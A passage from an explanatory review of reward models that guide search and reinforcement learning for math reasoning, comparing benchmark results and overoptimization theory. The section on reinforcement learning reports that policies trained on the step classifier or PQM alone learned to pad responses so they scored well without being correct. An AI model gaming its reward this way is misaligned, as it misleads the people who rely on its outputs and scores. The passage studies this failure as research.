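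### Beam search with up to 100 candidates

At each stage of the beam search experiments, the policy generates $N$ continuations in total. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. The conditional reward model, by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, multiplies the steps' probabilities of being correct.

| Reward model | Training data | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
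|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step classifier | Math-Shepherd | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| PQM | PUM's prefixes | 42.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Conditional reward model | Math-Shepherd | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| PUM | PUM's prefixes | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

As $N$ increased from 8 to 100, accuracy with the step classifier fell from 44.0 to 23.0 per cent, while accuracy with PQM rose from 45.0 to 53.0 per cent and with PUM from 60.0 to 73.6 per cent. All four reward models started from the same Qwen3 model, but the classifier and the conditional model were trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels, so the accuracy gap between them and PUM reflects differences in data as well as method.

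A score of 23 per cent is far worse than no search, since Llama solved 42 to 46 per cent of these problems with a single solution in the earlier experiments. Three worked examples in the paper suggest part of the reason. The classifier chose solutions two to four times as long as PUM's. Two of them started over after reaching the answer, and the third had the right equation for a tangent line but never simplified it into a final answer. If this happened often, many of the classifier's failures came from unfinished solutions rather than bad reasoning.

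The collapse isn't typical of step classifiers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran a similar beam search with Llama-3.1-8B and trained every reward model on the Math-Shepherd data. Their classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 39.7 per cent with $N=8$ to 39.5 with $N=100$, and PQM's went from 40.5 to 41.3. Their own conditional model, built like the others on Llama rather than Qwen3, reached 41.0 at both sizes, well below the 65.6 it scored in Zhou and colleagues' tests. When they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model instead, with a Qwen policy, accuracy rose from $N=8$ to $N=100$ for the classifier (55.7 to 60.1), PQM (57.9 to 61.1) and the conditional model (60.6 to 64.1). How much a reward model gains from a larger search evidently depends heavily on the model it is built on.

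### Finished solutions and training rewards

PUM also did well at best-of-N, although its training prefixes all stopped before the answer. With four policies and up to 128 solutions per problem, it was the best or nearly the best selector, and its advantage was clearest in large pools. The results on AIME 2025 were noisier. For PQM, Zhou and colleagues compared the last, lowest and average step scores and found that the last worked best, as expected of a score that represents the chance of success.

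Reinforcement learning tests a reward model more harshly than search does, because training moves the policy toward whatever raises the reward. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward model, both alone and combined with a reward for correct final answers. The table shows average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | Alone | With the answer reward |
|---|---|---|
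| None | | 55.2 |
| Step classifier | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| PQM | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| PUM | 57.2 | 58.1 |

With the classifier or PQM alone, accuracy rose and then collapsed because the policy had learned to write longer responses that scored well without being correct. Training with PUM stayed stable and outperformed training with the answer reward by two points.

The reward formulas differed, however. PUM and PQM rewarded each part of a response by the change in score it produced, so a part that changed nothing earned nothing. The classifier rewarded each step by its score minus 0.5, so every step scoring above 0.5 added to the total, and padding could raise the reward. This difference can't fully explain the collapse, because PQM collapsed too. But an experiment by Zhang, Shan and colleagues shows how much the formula can matter. Their conditional model estimates the chance $h$ that a step introduces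 the first error. They reward the step with $\ln(1-h)$, and a policy trained on this reward alone scored 77.8 per cent on MATH500. When they changed the reward to $1-h$ and kept the same reward model, training broke down and the score was 71.4 per cent.

### The winner's score is too high

A search that takes the highest of many noisy scores tends to select overestimates. Suppose every candidate has a true success chance of 0.50 and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 8 scores averages 0.64, and the highest of 100 averages 0.75. The larger search appears to find a better candidate, but the increase in score comes entirely from a larger error.

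Overestimation alone doesn't make accuracy fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if true quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The selected candidate is then worse than its score suggests, but a larger search still finds better candidates on average. For accuracy to fall, the errors must be worse at the top of the score range than elsewhere.

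A rare kind of error is enough. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right, and the reward model scores them all 0.8. It scores 98 per cent of the wrong ones 0.4, but the other 2 per cent contain a persuasive flaw and score 0.9. Best-of-N picks a right solution if the pool contains at least one and no persuasive wrong ones. The probability of this is $0.99^N-0.49^N$.

| Solutions | 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
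|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 90 | 92 | 82 | 37 |

This reward model ranks a right solution above a wrong one 98 per cent of the time, so it would score very well on a benchmark of pairs. Using it to search over 8 solutions is very effective, but using it to search over 100 is worse than making a single attempt. As the search grows, these errors eventually drive accuracy to zero, whereas false positives in binary scores only limit how far accuracy can rise.

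*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* proposes a formula for when to stop widening. If right candidates are better than wrong ones by $\Delta$ and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest useful pool is

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For $\Delta=2\sigma$ this is about 8. The derivation assumes exactly one right candidate however large the pool, so a wider search adds only wrong ones. Even then, picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates finds the right one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice. If the share of right candidates stays constant instead, and the errors are normal with equal spread, a larger pool always helps. The formula shows how sensitive a search is to noise, but it is too pessimistic to serve as a limit on $N$.

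### Selection pressure, data and depth

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect with GPT-3 models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. As best-of-N selected harder on a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. The change fitted

$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}},$$

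in tests with up to 60,000 responses per prompt. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The benefit peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows so slowly with $N$, a benefit that peaked at 100 responses would last until about 5 million.

More training data moves the peak to a larger number of samples. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, training on $M$ comparisons can support an improvement of order $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $K$ is the divergence from the original policy. For best-of-N, $K$ is close to $\ln N-1$, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The improvement grows far more slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises its limit by about 40 per cent.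 The formula fitted well in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though the experiments measured a larger reward model's score rather than correct answers.

Beam search can go wrong much sooner than best-of-N because it selects at every stage. If each stage has a 3 per cent chance of dropping every promising prefix, only 48 per cent of searches still have one after 24 stages. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how this risk builds up and proposes keeping prefixes that score well but differ from one another, so that prefixes sharing one misleading pattern are less likely to fill the beam. The method needs no training and improved on ordinary guided search by 17 to 35 per cent on average.

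Sampling methods avoid some of the danger because they don't try to maximize the score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) deliberately corrupted the scores and found that its sampling method held up better than beam search, most clearly on the science benchmark SciQA.

### Easy problems and rare answers

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied when reward models mislead a search. With 32 solutions per problem, best-of-N beat majority voting on hard MATH500 problems but lost to it on easy ones. Selecting by reward after MCTS gave a similar pattern. On an easy problem, most solutions agree on the right answer, so selecting by reward can only match the majority vote or replace its correct answer with a wrong one.

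*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) seems to contradict this, but it compares guided search with a different baseline, repeated sampling. Guided search began ahead and lost its lead as the number of samples grew, especially on hard and unfamiliar problems. Voting is weak on hard problems because right answers are rare, and a search that prunes early can lose them altogether.

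Li and colleagues also found that as samples grew, the reward model's top-scoring solution changed from right to wrong more often. The highest-scoring wrong solution usually had an answer that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. They infer that reward models score unusual solutions inaccurately because their training data rarely cover them. This is plausible, but on problems that the policy mostly solves, every wrong answer is rare, so some of the pattern would appear with any reward model. The temperature experiments are better evidence. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes solutions more varied, steadily lowered best-of-N accuracy, while majority-voting accuracy and the share of problems with at least one right solution held steady until the temperature passed 0.9.

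Their remedy, CRISP, generates solutions in rounds. It groups them by final answer and sums the normalised scores in each group, much as weighted best-of-N does. In the next round, the policy completes the opening steps of high-scoring solutions from the leading groups. If all the solutions reach the same answer, CRISP stops and returns it without using the reward model.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, with the Skywork process and outcome reward models.

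| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, process | Llama-3.1-8B, process | Llama-3.1-8B, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (no reward model) | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Best-of-N | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 60 | 62 | 53 |
| MCTS | 71 | 57 | 43 |
| CRISP | 76 | 67 | 49 |

With the process model, CRISP also beat beam search, which scored 73 and 56, and used fewer than half as many tokens. Adding up scores by answer can't explain this, because weighted best-of-N did no better than plain best-of-N. Most of the benefit probably came from reusing good openings and stopping early. With the outcome model and Llama, CRISP scored eight points below a simple vote. CRISP makes a fairly good reward model more useful but doesn't make up for a poor one.

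### Scores that keep their meaning

Zhang, Shan and colleagues designed their conditional reward model so that its scores would be comparable across solutions and problems. With $h(k)$ for the error chance $h$ at step $k$, the score of a prefix of $t$ steps is

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-h(k)\right).$$

Training raises $S$ at the last step of a solution if its answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, training also raises the estimated probability that the first error occurred at the labeled step.

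That last term decides whether a larger search helps. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained versions that used the error location for only some of the wrong solutions, and kept everything else the same. These are best-of-N accuracies on MATH500:

| Wrong solutions with a located error | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 57.2 | 55.0 |
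| All | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

With final-answer labels alone, accuracy fell at every doubling of the pool, but with all the locations it rose slightly. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 6 points at $N=8$ and 18 points at $N=128$, so a test with a small pool would have missed most of it.

The scores are less comparable for prefixes than for finished solutions. By definition, $S(t)$ is only the chance that the reasoning contains no mistake so far, although Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe it as the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Like any correctness score, it should be close to 1 for a flawless start on a very hard problem, and it can't be used to distinguish an easy route from a difficult one until a mistake occurs.

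### Scoring doubtful prefixes again

A reward model could also report how far to trust each score. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, give an example in which a Math-Shepherd reward model scored a wrong step 0.85 and a right one 0.76. They then scored both steps repeatedly using Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The wrong step's scores varied much more, with a variance of 0.032 compared with 0.001 for the right step.

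Their search scores each prefix seven times in this way. It scores a prefix further if the scores vary a lot but the prefix could still compete with the best of those with reliable scores. This takes little time, since writing one reasoning step takes about as long as 18 scoring passes. The search then divides new continuations among the prefixes in proportion to $e^{\bar r/0.2}$, where $\bar r$ is a prefix's average score.

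Averaging removes the randomness that dropout adds, but not a mistake that the network makes every time. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the scores are right on average, which may not hold for unfamiliar reasoning. If the wrong step in the example still averaged 0.85 after more scoring, it would stay ahead of the right step, because the final formula doesn't include the variance. If these two steps were the only candidates, the right one would still receive 39 per cent of the continuations, whereas a beam search that keeps only one candidate would drop it.

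Across 15 combinations of policy and reward model, with 4 to 256 candidates, the method averaged 70.6 per cent on MATH500. The best earlier method, DORA, averaged 68.8 with the same amount of computation. A version that learns its settings by reinforcement learning averaged 72.4 in the paper's table, though the text gives 73.7. Removing the uncertainty estimates from the basic version lowered accuracy from 87.7 to 85.6 per cent when a Qwen reward model scored a Qwen policy's outputs. When the older Math-Shepherd model scored Llama's outputs, accuracy fell more, from 64.5 to 57.7.
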